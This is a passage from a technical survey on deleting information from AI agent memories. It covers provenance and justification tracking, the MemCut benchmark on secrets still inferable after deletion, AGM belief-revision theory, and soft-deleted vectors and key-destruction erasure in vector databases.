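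Developers can record links between an item and its source records in two main ways. The software can log everything the model had in its context, but this includes records the model didn't use. Alternatively, the model can cite the records it used, but this misses some links. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that relied on such citations. It missed 16.9% of the items that had changed after edits to the source records, and 32.4% after the user redefined a term such as "important contact". Most of the misses involved a relevant record that arrived after the model had written the item, so the model could not have cited it. Citations worked much better for deletions, because they named the deleted record.

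The best time to record a link is when the agent draws the conclusion. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that remember which items have passed a check. In one example, a software library passes because a component it uses passes, and the component passes because its signing key is valid. Much later, the agent receives a notice that the key has been revoked, but the notice doesn't mention the library. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts still published 62% of the items that failed for such indirect reasons. With the researchers' system, Tether, the model lists what each verdict depends on when it stores the verdict, which cut the figure to 0.3%. When the chats described those dependencies in a different session from the verdict, the figure rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

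Reconstructing the links later is harder. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its records without tracking sources has lost the links that a deletion would need to follow. A model can try to infer them from the text, but Arya (2026), in *RECON*, found this difficult for the models of the time. The test used long criminal, medical and financial case files in which a piece of evidence turned out to be invalid. The systems had to identify which conclusions no longer held and which had other support. The best model that read the whole file scored 0.361 out of 1 on these questions, and the best memory system scored 0.708.

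### Should the order ban survive?

Suppose the company corrects the audit claim, and the provenance graph links it to "Do not order from Norvik". MemoRepair would withdraw the ban, then check whether the remaining records support a new version. If the audit was the only reason for the ban, they don't, and the ban stays withdrawn.

If Norvik was also banned for its late deliveries, the ban should remain only if they were a sufficient reason by themselves. A plain list of sources, such as "audit claim, late deliveries", doesn't show whether they were.

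Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, proposes a record that does. When the agent creates an item, it also writes down one or more sets of evidence, $S_1, \ldots, S_m$, each of which would be enough to justify the item. If $D$ is the evidence that someone deletes, the item survives exactly when

$$S_i \cap D = \varnothing \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

In other words, at least one sufficient set has to be untouched. Here $a$ is the audit claim and $d$ is the late deliveries.

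| Why the agent banned Norvik | Recorded sets | Without the audit claim |
|---|---|---|
| The audit was the only reason | $\{a\}$ | The ban falls |
| Either reason was enough | $\{a\}$ and $\{d\}$ | The ban survives |
| Only the two together were enough | $\{a, d\}$ | The ban falls |

*PACMI* (2026) traces this idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored a justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed.

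Simpler rules get the last row of the table wrong. *Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps a relation as long as any of its source conversations remains. If the system listed the late deliveries as a source of the ban, it would keep the ban even if both reasons had been necessary. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its repair method, which keeps the whole of a travel plan that fixes both a destination and a budget when one sound source supports only the destination.

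That method does prevent a different mistake. After the audit claim is deleted, the March summary still mentions trouble with Norvik, which could be mistaken for a second reason for the ban even though it came from the audit claim. The method counts only evidence from outside the affected group, so two items that share a bad source can't justify each other.

This rule could fail on the near-duplicate from the later chat. If a colleague typed "Norvik's audit came back as a fail" after hearing it from the agent, the message would appear in the graph as an independent source. The company therefore has to find and remove restatements of the false claim before deciding what the remaining evidence supports.

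### Testing the agent's account of its reasons

The quality of Choudhary's sets depends on the model that writes them. To test them, Choudhary had a Claude Sonnet model build a knowledge graph from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of which came from papers that had since been retracted. Choudhary then removed the evidence from the retracted papers. For each affected item, the model was given the remaining evidence and asked five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. An item survived if the model said yes at least four times, failed if it said yes at most once, and was otherwise left undecided. A second test removed every statement that used a particular type of relation.

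The sets were fairly reliable for narrow claims that two names meant the same thing. Their predictions matched the test in 68% of cases after the retractions and 85% in the second test. For summaries, they matched in only 33% and 36% of cases, and every error kept a summary that the model no longer supported. Those two tests determined the status of only 28 summaries, but the pattern was similar in ten further deletions, where the sets wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries.

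The company can test the ban in the same way. It gives the agent the supplier records without the audit claim or anything built on it, and asks five times whether it would ban Norvik. If the answer is consistently no, the company removes the ban. If the answers are split, the company can use an idea from Tether, which marks such a verdict as unsettled and leaves the agent to check again. Marking the ban as unsettled fits the evidence, since losing the audit claim doesn't show that Norvik is a good supplier.

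This test can mislead because a model may reach the old conclusion from its general knowledge, even when none of the remaining records support it. For a privacy request, someone has to check that the remaining records themselves support the conclusion.

### Rewriting the parts that remain

Only part of the March summary needs to be deleted. Choudhary found that summaries did badly because the model supplied evidence for individual sentences, but the software treated each set of evidence as support for the whole summary. The software could therefore keep an entire summary when only one of its sentences was still supported.

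Storing separate sets for each sentence largely solved the problem. Predictions based on these sets matched the test for 100% of sentences after the retractions and 88% in the second test. Removing only the unsupported sentences saved 33 of the 35 affected summaries. For the March summary, this would mean cutting the remark about trouble with Norvik and keeping the rest. However, the new format led the model to write 857 sentences averaging 7 words instead of 181 averaging 16, and some readers may find such summaries choppy.

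Some derived items must be recalculated rather than cut. Suppose the agent keeps a list of "suppliers to watch", defined as those with at least two incidents in six months. If Norvik's audit failure is deleted, the agent has to recount Norvik's incidents. Xu and colleagues found that small models are poor at this. After a deletion, Qwen3.5-9B got only 11.8% of the changed values of this kind right, compared with 68.1% of simpler facts. A hand-written program got all of the counted values right.

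A stronger model narrows the gap. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the changed values right when given every relevant record, but only 50% when a search selected the records. Reading every relevant record took up to 44,357 tokens per value. A short program takes less compute for a rule that runs often, but it has to check that its records still exist. Programs that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for itself often kept returning values from deleted records.

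If the company rebuilds the whole memory without the deleted record and compares it with the old one, the model's random variation can hide the effect of the deletion. When Choudhary tried this, two builds from exactly the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. The company would learn more by testing the order ban and the other affected items one at a time.

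## Facts that the remaining records still imply

Software can follow links from a deleted record to find whatever the agent derived from it, but this misses records that arrived separately and imply the same fact. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a firm their company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife, and later asks it to forget this. The software deletes the message and every summary that drew on it. A contract, a company filing, a dinner invitation and a staff list remain, and anyone who reads them together can work out the deleted fact, even though none of them contains it.

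Zhang and colleagues built this case for MemCut, a benchmark they published in October 2026. MemCut tests whether a reader can still infer a secret after it has been deleted.

### One secret and seven ordinary messages

In the example, Nina Shah owns the firm, Arden Advisory, and her husband, Ravi Shah, is the company's chief financial officer (CFO). Without the user's own message, a reader has to establish four links to infer the secret. Two messages support each link, and one message, E2, supports two of the links.

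| Link | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | E1: the third-quarter contract | E2: a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden |
| Nina owns Arden | E3: a filing that names her as sole owner | E4: her engagement letter as owner |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | E5: a dinner that the couple are hosting | E6: a table for their wedding anniversary |
| Ravi is the CFO | E2 again | E7: a staff list entry |

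The reader needs at least one message from every row to infer the fact. Once the user's own message is gone, deleting both messages in any one row is therefore enough to prevent the inference. Deleting one message from each of several rows may not prevent it, because without E1, E3 and E5, for example, the reader can still use E2, E4 and E6.

A sufficient set is a combination of messages that implies the secret but would not if any one message were removed. This secret has eight sufficient sets. Four consist of E2, one message about ownership and one about the marriage. The other four use E1 and E7 in place of E2.

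Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of sufficient sets, and $X$ the messages that the software deletes. MemCut counts the secret as forgotten when

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The deletion has to include every direct statement and at least one message from every sufficient set. In the Norvik example, an intact set of evidence was a good reason to keep the conclusion about the order ban, but here it is a leak because the deleted fact can still be inferred from it.

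### How MemCut measures what survives

MemCut contains 456 secrets in fifteen invented conversations about work, family and social life. The conversations cover one to three months and average 2,893 messages. The researchers designed each secret and its evidence by hand, and GPT-6 turned the designs into dialogue.

An average secret has eight evidence messages, spread over eight sessions. These messages form about sixteen sufficient sets, and the smallest deletion that breaks every set averages three messages and never exceeds five. Each secret also has about 27 decoys, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel.

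The test for each secret is a question with four possible answers that differ in one detail. An LLM may decline to answer, and it passes only if it answers correctly with the options in two different orders. In a check, Qwen3.8-Flash recovered 96% to 99% of secrets from their combined evidence, but none from the single most useful message or from the question alone.

The benchmark asks the question in two ways:

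- **Native recovery** is the share of secrets the model gets right when the memory system runs its usual search. It measures what the assistant can still tell someone who asks.
- **Residual recovery** is the share the same model gets right when the researchers hand it every surviving item that traces back to the disclosure or the evidence. It measures what the memory still supports.

The researchers tried three ways of deleting. The first removes the disclosure and everything derived from it, which would be possible with a complete provenance graph. The second also searches the memory once, using the user's request as the query, and deletes the ten closest messages. The third gives an LLM the twenty closest messages and has it choose ten to delete.

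The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each cell gives native recovery, then residual recovery, in percent. The first two systems store the conversation word for word and retrieve either single messages or whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries, while Nemori and LightMem rewrite more of what they store.

| Memory | Before deletion | Disclosure deleted | Ten more, by search rank | Ten more, by LLM |
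|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 95 / 100 | 60 / 98 | 23 / 60 | 10 / 44 |
| Whole sessions | 63 / 100 | 24 / 99 | 16 / 72 | 10 / 57 |
| MemoryBank | 90 / 100 | 40 / 93 | 23 / 81 | 16 / 72 |
| Nemori | 95 / 98 | 59 / 85 | 42 / 67 | 30 / 52 |
| LightMem | 86 / 98 | 66 / 89 | 35 / 55 | 23 / 42 |

Deleting the disclosure left residual recovery at 85% to 99% across the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Ten further deletions chosen by an LLM lowered it to between 39% and 76%.

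Asking the assistant becomes a worse test after a cleanup. In the first row, the assistant ends up answering only 10% of the questions, while the surviving evidence still gives away 44% of the secrets. The researchers call the difference, as a share of residual recovery, the hidden-risk share:

$$\frac{44.3 - 10.3}{44.3} \approx 77\%.$$

It was 5% before any deletion. A likely reason is that the cleanup removes the easiest messages to find, and the assistant has trouble finding the rest with its own search.

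Residual recovery probably overstates what a casual snooper would learn, because the model is given a few relevant items picked from thousands of messages and only has to choose the right answer from four. The researchers also planted the evidence, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real conversations contain such evidence. But a determined snooper has an easier task than the number of messages suggests, because an average conversation is about 116,000 tokens long, which many current models can read at once.

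### Why the cleanup missed the evidence

In the Arden case, the user writes, "Forget that the firm we hired belongs to our CFO's wife." A similarity search ranks the contract third and the filing fourteenth. The other evidence ranks between 22nd and 141st, behind messages that only share words with the request, such as one about an advisory budget and one about a different Nina in human resources.

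With the single-message store, the researchers let the LLM choose up to ten messages from lists of different lengths.

| Length of the list | Evidence the LLM deleted | Can a reader still work out the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | E1 | Yes |
| 20 | E1, E3 | Yes |
| 30 | E1, E3 | Yes |
| 40 | E1, E3, E5 | Yes |
| 50 | E1, E3, E5, E6 | No |
| 60 | E1, E3, E4, E5, E6 | No |

The note that Ravi hired Arden (E2) was on the list from 30 onwards. Deleting it along with the contract would have broken the first link, but the LLM never selected it, since it looks like a routine record of a hire. The deletion succeeded at 50, when both messages about the marriage were on the list.

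The same pattern held in a larger test with 144 secrets. With twenty candidates and ten deletions, residual recovery in the single-message store was 52%. Deleting all twenty lowered it by only about one percentage point and removed ten more messages unrelated to the secret. Increasing the candidates to sixty while still deleting ten lowered it to 40% and removed slightly fewer unrelated messages. Finding the evidence was therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of deletions allowed.

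A list of twenty candidates contained about 4.5 of a secret's eight evidence messages in the single-message store and in LightMem, and only three in MemoryBank. Even with sixty candidates, the deletions in the first two systems broke 92% to 93% of a secret's sufficient sets on average, but the model could still recover 31% to 40% of the secrets, because one intact set is enough to recover a secret.

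Across 132 combinations of settings, residual recovery closely followed

$$\text{residual recovery (\%)} \approx 13\,(8.2 - k),$$

where $k$ is the average number of evidence messages deleted per secret. With four deleted, the formula gives 55%. It reaches zero only when nearly all the evidence is gone, although three well-chosen deletions would be enough for an average secret. The gap is the price of deleting messages because they resemble the request, without working out which ones depend on each other.

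Chains of relationships like the Arden one were the hardest to forget. They needed the fewest deletions, 2.7 on average, but 72% were still recoverable after the LLM's cleanup, compared with 24% of secrets that depended on adding up several values. Both percentages exclude the whole-session store. Removing any one value makes the sum unrecoverable, and the messages that contain the values tend to resemble the request. The model also makes arithmetic mistakes, so the records may still imply some of the sums that it failed to recover.

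A better search could follow names. Every evidence message in the Arden case names or refers to Ravi, Nina or Arden. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following those names could bring a complete set of deletions into a list of ten, but they haven't tested it.

### Truth maintenance works from reasons to conclusions

Computer scientists and philosophers studied this problem decades before AI agents had memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Logic of Belief Revision* traces one branch of the work to Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance systems, which withdraw a conclusion when its justification fails.

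*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agent memory with a system called StateGraph. Doyle's system was given its justifications, whereas StateGraph uses an LLM to look for them in past conversations. For each possible link, the LLM judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise were no longer valid. StateGraph then withdraws a conclusion only if it strictly depended on the failed premise and no independent support remains.

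That is sensible when the world changes, but it would work against the user in the Arden case. With the disclosure gone, the filing and the dinner would count as independent support for the secret, so the system would have reason to retain it.

To forget a conclusion, a system must work backward from it to the premises and give some of them up. Truth maintenance systems could do this when they met a contradiction, by tracing it through stored justifications to an assumption they could retract. But nobody in the Arden conversation had derived the secret from the seven messages, so the memory contains no justification to trace.

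### Contraction and the success postulate

The AGM theory of belief change avoids this difficulty because it defines contraction in terms of everything a set of beliefs implies, including conclusions no one has drawn.

Write $\mathrm{Cn}(K)$ for everything that follows logically from a set of beliefs $K$. The success postulate for contraction is

$$\text{if } p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing), \text{ then } p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p).$$

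After contraction by $p$, the remaining beliefs must not imply $p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth, which follows from any set. Deleting the Arden disclosure fails this test because the other messages still imply the secret.

Deleting everything would pass, so the theory also needs a way to limit the loss. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) does this with partial meet contraction. This method takes the largest subsets of the original beliefs that don't imply $p$, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. The stored messages about Arden have four such subsets, each of which leaves out the disclosure and one row of the table. Selecting one subset removes two evidence messages. Selecting all four removes all seven, because every message is missing from at least one subset.

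In 1994 Hansson, in *Kernel contraction*, generalised this method in a form that is almost exactly MemCut's condition. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies $p$, so MemCut's sufficient sets are kernels. A message that states the secret outright is a kernel by itself. Fermé, Saez and Sanz restate the definitions formally. For a set $A$ whose collection of kernels is $A \perp\!\!\!\perp p$, an incision function $\sigma$ chooses what to remove under two rules:

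$$\sigma(A \perp\!\!\!\perp p) \subseteq \bigcup (A \perp\!\!\!\perp p),$$

$$\text{if } \varnothing \neq B \in A \perp\!\!\!\perp p, \text{ then } B \cap \sigma(A \perp\!\!\!\perp p) \neq \varnothing.$$

The first condition allows it to remove only beliefs that belong to some kernel, and the second requires it to remove at least one belief from each kernel. The contracted set is whatever remains.

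These rules still permit unnecessary deletions. An incision function could remove E1, E2 and E3 along with the disclosure. E3, the ownership filing, belongs to a kernel, but it didn't need to be removed because removing E1 and E2 already breaks the first link. Partial meet contraction would keep it. MemCut's cleanup does worse than either method, since it often leaves a kernel intact while deleting messages that belong to no kernel.

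The theory assumes a perfect reasoner and treats a fact as either following from the records or not, but a real reader can also guess. If the memory still mentions a dinner with "Ravi and Nina", someone might suspect that they are married even though no message states it. Breaking every sufficient set on a list can therefore still leave a strong hint of the fact.

### If the user mentions the secret again

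The most disputed AGM postulate is recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

The recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything that was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where this looks right: someone who stops believing they have a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to be back where they started.

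Suppose the assistant deletes the Arden disclosure and both messages about the marriage, and a month later the user mentions the secret again. Recovery would require the dinner and the anniversary booking to come back too. An ordinary message store cannot restore them, and there is no reason to want it to, since who owns Arden is not evidence about a restaurant booking.

In AGM contraction, adding a removed belief back restores everything that was removed with it, because AGM works on sets that contain all their own consequences. If the set contains the booking, it also contains "if Arden belongs to the CFO's wife, the couple have a table booked". Contraction removes the secret and the booking but keeps this conditional, so adding the secret back restores the booking. In a real memory, the conditional would be a serious leak because it contains the secret and preserves the content of a message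 that the software was supposed to delete.

Logicians have other objections to recovery. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The person later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would then require the person to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for both is the novel.

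Recovery generally fails for belief bases, which are sets of separately held beliefs that need not include everything those beliefs imply. An agent's stored messages are much closer to a belief base. To prevent needless loss, the theory of bases instead uses a postulate called relevance, which allows contraction to remove a belief only if that belief would help to imply $p$ in combination with others that could have stayed.

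### Would the user want the anniversary booking deleted?

The user in the Arden case asked the assistant to forget one fact, but meeting the success postulate means deleting at least two more messages, each true and harmless on its own. Some are also useful, since the company needs its contract and an assistant that can't name the CFO will be annoying to work with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evidence messages can serve legitimate tasks, but they didn't measure what users would lose from deleting them.

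Some users want more than the literal statement removed. BEMULA, for example, includes requests to forget a fact the user had never stated. How much to remove depends mostly on who else can use the memory. If only the user can, and they don't want to see the subject mentioned, suppression may be enough. If colleagues share the assistant, the evidence matters, because they could ask about Arden directly or find the original messages.

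The choice of link also depends on what those colleagues already know. Deleting the staff list entry and the note about the hire would protect very little, since everyone at the company knows who the CFO is. Deleting the messages about the dinner and the anniversary table would probably lose the least useful information, especially once the dates have passed. But if most of the office knows that Ravi and Nina are married, deleting those messages won't help, and the ownership records have to be deleted instead, though the filing may be public anyway.

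AGM theorists rank beliefs by "entrenchment", a measure of how useful each one is, and give up the least entrenched first. The memory doesn't contain this ranking, so the software should probably ask the user. It could show two or three ways to stop the remaining records from implying the fact, and list what each would delete. Editing records could reduce the loss further, for example by changing the record of the anniversary booking to mention only a table for two. MemCut tests only the deletion of whole messages, so it doesn't show how well such edits would work.

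The problem mostly affects secrets that are true. Accurate records can't strictly imply a false belief, such as the belief that Norvik failed its audit, although they may still suggest it.

### Kumiho keeps the old versions

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies belief revision theory to Kumiho, the graph memory that leaves outdated versions out of normal retrieval. Each memory is an item with a series of revisions, and nobody can change a revision once it exists. Movable tags such as "current" mark the revisions that make up the agent's present beliefs.

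In Park's example, a user prefers warm colours and then changes their mind. Kumiho creates a "cool tones" revision, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the "current" tag to the new revision. An earlier decision to use an earth-tone palette is recorded as depending on the old preference. The AnalyzeImpact operation follows such dependencies and reports the palette for review, and the agent decides whether to change it.

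To contract a belief, Kumiho removes the tag from every revision that explicitly contains it, or marks the whole item as deprecated. Both steps suppress the belief without deleting it. Kumiho also records every movement of a tag, so an operator can look up what the agent believed on an earlier date. The original conversations are outside the graph, in the user's storage, and have to be deleted separately.

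Kumiho isn't designed to remove facts that other records imply. If one revision contains $B$ and another contains "if $B$ then $A$", contracting by $A$ leaves both in place. Park chose this design to avoid working out everything that the memory implies. On the Arden secret, contraction would hide the disclosure but leave the other seven messages available to the agent, roughly as MemCut's first deletion method does.

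Kumiho can also hide too much. If one revision contains beliefs $A$, $B$ and $C$, removing its tag to contract $A$ also hides $B$ and $C$, and adding $A$ back later doesn't restore them. Park accepts this failure of recovery on principle, and quotes Makinson, one of the AGM theory's three founders, who wrote in 1987 that recovery was the only basic postulate "open to query". To restore the old state, an operator can move the tag to the earlier revision.

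The loss of $B$ and $C$ is harder to reconcile with the relevance postulate, which Park claims to satisfy. The proof treats $B$ as relevant because it shared a revision with $A$. But the postulate requires $B$ to help imply $A$, and according to the proof, putting $B$ back doesn't restore $A$.

Park reports that Kumiho passed all 49 of its automated tests of seven postulates. The success postulate tested is the one for revision, which requires a newly added belief to be present afterwards. The tests therefore give no evidence about whether a contracted belief still follows from the rest. The unnecessary loss is simple to avoid by storing one belief per item, which Kumiho already supports.

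## Deleted data on disk and erasure by destroying keys

When a developer deletes an entry from a vector memory, searches stop returning it to the agent, but the database often leaves its embedding, and sometimes its text, in the files on disk. The leftover data therefore matters mainly for secrets such as a diagnosis, which anyone who obtains the files may be able to read.

### Why vector indexes mark entries instead of removing them

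Many vector databases search with a graph called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), in which each embedding is a point linked to some of its neighbours. Mishra, Naamad and colleagues (2025) describe how the search works in *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks*. It starts in a top layer with few points and long links, and moves at each step to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current point, it drops to the next layer, which has more points and shorter links. The bottom layer contains every point, but the search visits only a small part of it.

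Each point therefore also helps searches reach other points. Suppose the main route to the entry about Halvorsen's audit runs through the entry about Norvik's. If the database removes the Norvik entry and its links, a later search for the Halvorsen entry may stop before reaching it.

The database could repair the gap by linking all of the removed point's neighbours to each other, and Mishra and colleagues prove that searches would then be unaffected. But a point with 64 neighbours could need 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 links, and every extra link slows later searches. Their method, SPatch, keeps only the most useful of these links. They write that the industry standard is to mark the point with a "tombstone", so that searches still pass through it but leave it out of the results, and to rebuild the whole index from time to time.

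Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compared three methods: marking points as deleted, removing them without repairing the graph, and rebuilding the index. Marking was the fastest, but search accuracy fell as updates accumulated. Rebuilding gave the best search performance afterwards but was slow when deletions came in small batches. For applications that need high accuracy, they suggest marking points until accuracy is about to fall below a target, then rebuilding. This is sensible for a shop's catalogue, but it makes the date of erasure for a privacy request depend on search accuracy.

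### What the Ghost Vectors study found on disk

In *Ghost Vectors* (June 2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested what soft deletion leaves behind. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems, deleted 500, and then tried to read the index files directly, bypassing the database's normal interface.

A ChromaDB query for a deleted article returned nothing, but the index file still contained all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals.

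The search library Faiss returned all 5,000 vectors because its HNSW index has no delete function, so this is more a missing feature than a failed deletion. According to the Faiss wiki, removing a vector "would destroy the graph structure", so an application built on Faiss has to keep its own list of deleted items.

The evidence that Weaviate keeps deleted vectors is weaker. The researchers couldn't read its file format. Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, and they inferred from this that the vectors remained. But a database that records each deletion will grow at first even if it removes the data later. According to Weaviate's *Vector index*, Weaviate clears tombstones, the markers for deleted items, in the background, by default every five minutes.

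### Turning a vector back into text

A leftover vector is a list of numbers, so the researchers used Vec2Text, a model trained to reconstruct text from embeddings. It generates a draft text, compares the draft's embedding with the leftover vector, and revises the draft to bring the two closer.

On 98 biographies of living people, the model recovered 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of locations and 6.2% of organisations. A fluent model will guess some of these correctly, so the researchers also tried the 50 deleted records whose details appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered a correct detail from nine. On 1,000 invented patient records, which they treat as close to a best case for the attacker, the model recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers.

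The researchers scored text reconstructed from vectors from 0 to 1 by how much of the original wording it contained in the right order. Reconstructions of Wikipedia articles scored 0.207, while those of real intensive-care notes scored about 0.005. After the researchers trained the model on medical text and changed how it generated output, the score rose to 0.232 on the notes they retained. An attacker with a general tool would probably have failed to recover the notes, but the vectors stay on disk, and someone can try again later with a better tool.

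Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but their experiments don't support this. They used other embedding models only to rate finished reconstructions, and the attack scored 0.020 when they ran it on OpenAI's embeddings.

The attacker needs the raw files, for example from a stolen backup, a badly configured cloud folder or a dishonest administrator. Someone who can only send queries to the database gets no vectors to reconstruct.

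Soft-deleted vectors have little influence on the agent because their text never enters its context. They can still affect which live entries a search finds, since the search passes through them. In a test with 1,000 vectors and 50 deletions, 95% of result lists differed between soft and true deletion. But every query in the test was very close to a deleted vector, where a difference is most likely, so ordinary searches would probably change much less.

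### Getting deleted vectors out of the live files

Qdrant's *Optimizer* describes how the vector database, which stores its points in segments, rebuilds a segment without the deleted points once enough have accumulated. In the sample configuration, this happens when a segment has at least 1,000 points and more than 20% of them are deleted. A segment of 5,000 memories therefore needs more than 1,000 deletions, and a segment of 900 is too small to trigger this kind of rebuild. Rebuilding for another reason, such as merging small segments, also removes the deleted points, but a user waiting for one diagnosis to disappear can't tell when that will happen. The operator can lower both limits.

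Weaviate's five-minute cleanup may also leave deleted data on disk. A reply in the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* warns that clearing every tombstone doesn't free the disk space immediately. In *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, the user afstkla reported no reduction in size more than 48 hours after deleting over half of a database's objects. Unfreed space doesn't prove that anyone could read the old vectors, but the operator can't assume they are gone.

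Chroma has a command that shrinks the database, but Chroma's *Vacuum* says most users rarely need it and doesn't mention deleted vectors. Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance* describes a separate tool that rebuilds the HNSW index. By default, it keeps a backup of the old index, so anyone using it for a privacy request has to delete the backup too.

A small memory can avoid most of this by using a flat index, which compares the query with every vector and has no graph to damage. Faiss supports removing vectors from flat indexes, and each removal shrinks the index. Weaviate recommends flat indexes for small collections, and its experimental "dynamic" index switches to HNSW only above 10,000 objects by default. An agent with a few thousand memories probably doesn't need HNSW.

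None of these measures affects existing copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed text just as well from an index file copied before a rebuild.

### Mem0's history table

Deleted text can also survive outside the vector index. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of Mem0 2.2.1 and found that it keeps a second, unencrypted database of raw messages and each memory's history. When someone deletes a memory, Mem0 writes the old text into the history table.

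In one test, the researchers gave Mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets: a door code, the name of the building's manager and a confirmation number from a vet. Mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for each secret's topic and deleted every match, which removed three memories and left no live memory that mentioned a secret. All three secrets remained on disk, in both the history table and the vector store's database file. In a run with 60 messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, and six secrets remained in the history table.

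Mem0 advises repeating the search after a deletion, but that would not have revealed any of this. The history is there by design and is useful for finding out how the Norvik mistake arose. For a privacy request, the developer has to clear the history separately.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

To erase a record completely, an operator normally has to find every copy, including those in backups that are hard to rewrite. If the operator encrypts each item when storing it, destroying the key later makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, wherever they are.

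Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version for vector databases called epoch key rotation. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts that user's old vectors, destroys the key and uses a new one for later data. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the researchers recovered no personal details afterward. But copies made before the encryption stay readable, so the software would have to encrypt vectors from the start to cover earlier backups.

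The key has to be handled as carefully as the data. If the software keeps its keys in SQLite, a common file-based database, an ordinary delete command leaves the old key in the file's unused pages. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in separate hardware. Their system also produces a signed record of each deletion, which proves that the operator recorded the event, but other copies of the key may still exist.

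Encrypting each item separately still leaves derived memories readable, because they have keys of their own.

### How Linera links the keys

Linera, which Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, makes the key to each item depend on the keys to everything the model saw when it wrote that item. It works as follows:

1. The software gives each item a random tag $t$. For a source record, such as a message from the user, it computes the key $F(S, t)$ from the tag and a master secret $S$.
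2. When the model writes a derived memory, the software records everything in the model's context as that memory's parents. This includes the new messages, any recent ones shown with them, and any memories that a search returned.
3. The software combines the parents' keys with a value for the new item's own tag to get the new key.
4. It encrypts the item with that key before storing it.
5. To forget an item, it alters $S$ so that $S$ can no longer produce the value for that item's tag.

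For an item $o$ with parents $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, the third step is

$$k_o = \mathrm{HKDF}(k_{p_1} \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, k_{p_m} \,\Vert\, F(S, t_o)),$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the values end to end, and HKDF is a standard function that turns them into one key. Anyone missing even one of the inputs can't compute the result. (The full formula also includes a label for the item.)

Suppose Alice sends her agent a new door code on Monday. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The summary's key depends on the key to Alice's message, and the profile's key depends on the summary's. When Alice asks the agent to forget her message, the software makes one change to $S$, which makes all three items unreadable, including their copies in last night's backup. The software doesn't have to locate the summary or the profile.

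The software can alter $S$ for one tag without affecting the others because it derives each tag's value from a tree of numbers called seeds. Suppose tags had three bits, so there were eight of them. $S$ starts as the single seed at the top of the tree. A hash function turns it into two seeds, one for tags starting with 0 and one for tags starting with 1, and keeps splitting seeds this way until there are eight values at the bottom, one for each tag. To forget tag 010, the software keeps three seeds: the one for all tags starting with 1, the one for tags starting with 00, and the one for 011. These still produce $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$ of the eight values. The software erases the seeds above them, and nobody can recover the value for 010 because the hash function can't be reversed. Linera's tags have 32 bits, so each request adds at most 32 seeds to $S$.

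Derived memories have their own tags, so the company can also forget one while keeping its sources. In the Norvik case, forgetting the mistaken fact would also remove the order ban and the summary, but keep the inspector's accurate email.

Embeddings need protection as well, so Linera encrypts them in groups, with a key that depends on the keys of every item in the group. It decrypts the group before forgetting an item, then stores a new version without the deleted vectors. Old copies of the group can no longer be opened.

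The security proof assumes that the attacker never saw $S$ as it was before the request. Anyone with an old copy of $S$ could decrypt everything, so the operator has to keep $S$ out of ordinary backups, for example by storing it in a hardware security module. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator could show that no key exists anywhere for the forgotten data, but their proof shows only that the altered $S$ can't produce one. A user still has to trust that the operator didn't keep the original.

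### How many secrets an attacker recovered

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, each between two people. They planted messages with made-up secrets, such as a five-digit door code and an invented name for the building's manager, and had a model write the agent's memory from each session. They then used Linera to erase the planted messages and gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

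The table counts a secret as recovered if the attacker found the exact secret in a readable record or in the raw bytes of a file, used a vector to pick the true sentence from 100 candidates, or found a derived memory that still mentioned the secret's topic. The smaller test used Qwen2.5-1.5B on five conversations, and the larger one used Qwen2.5-7B on ten.

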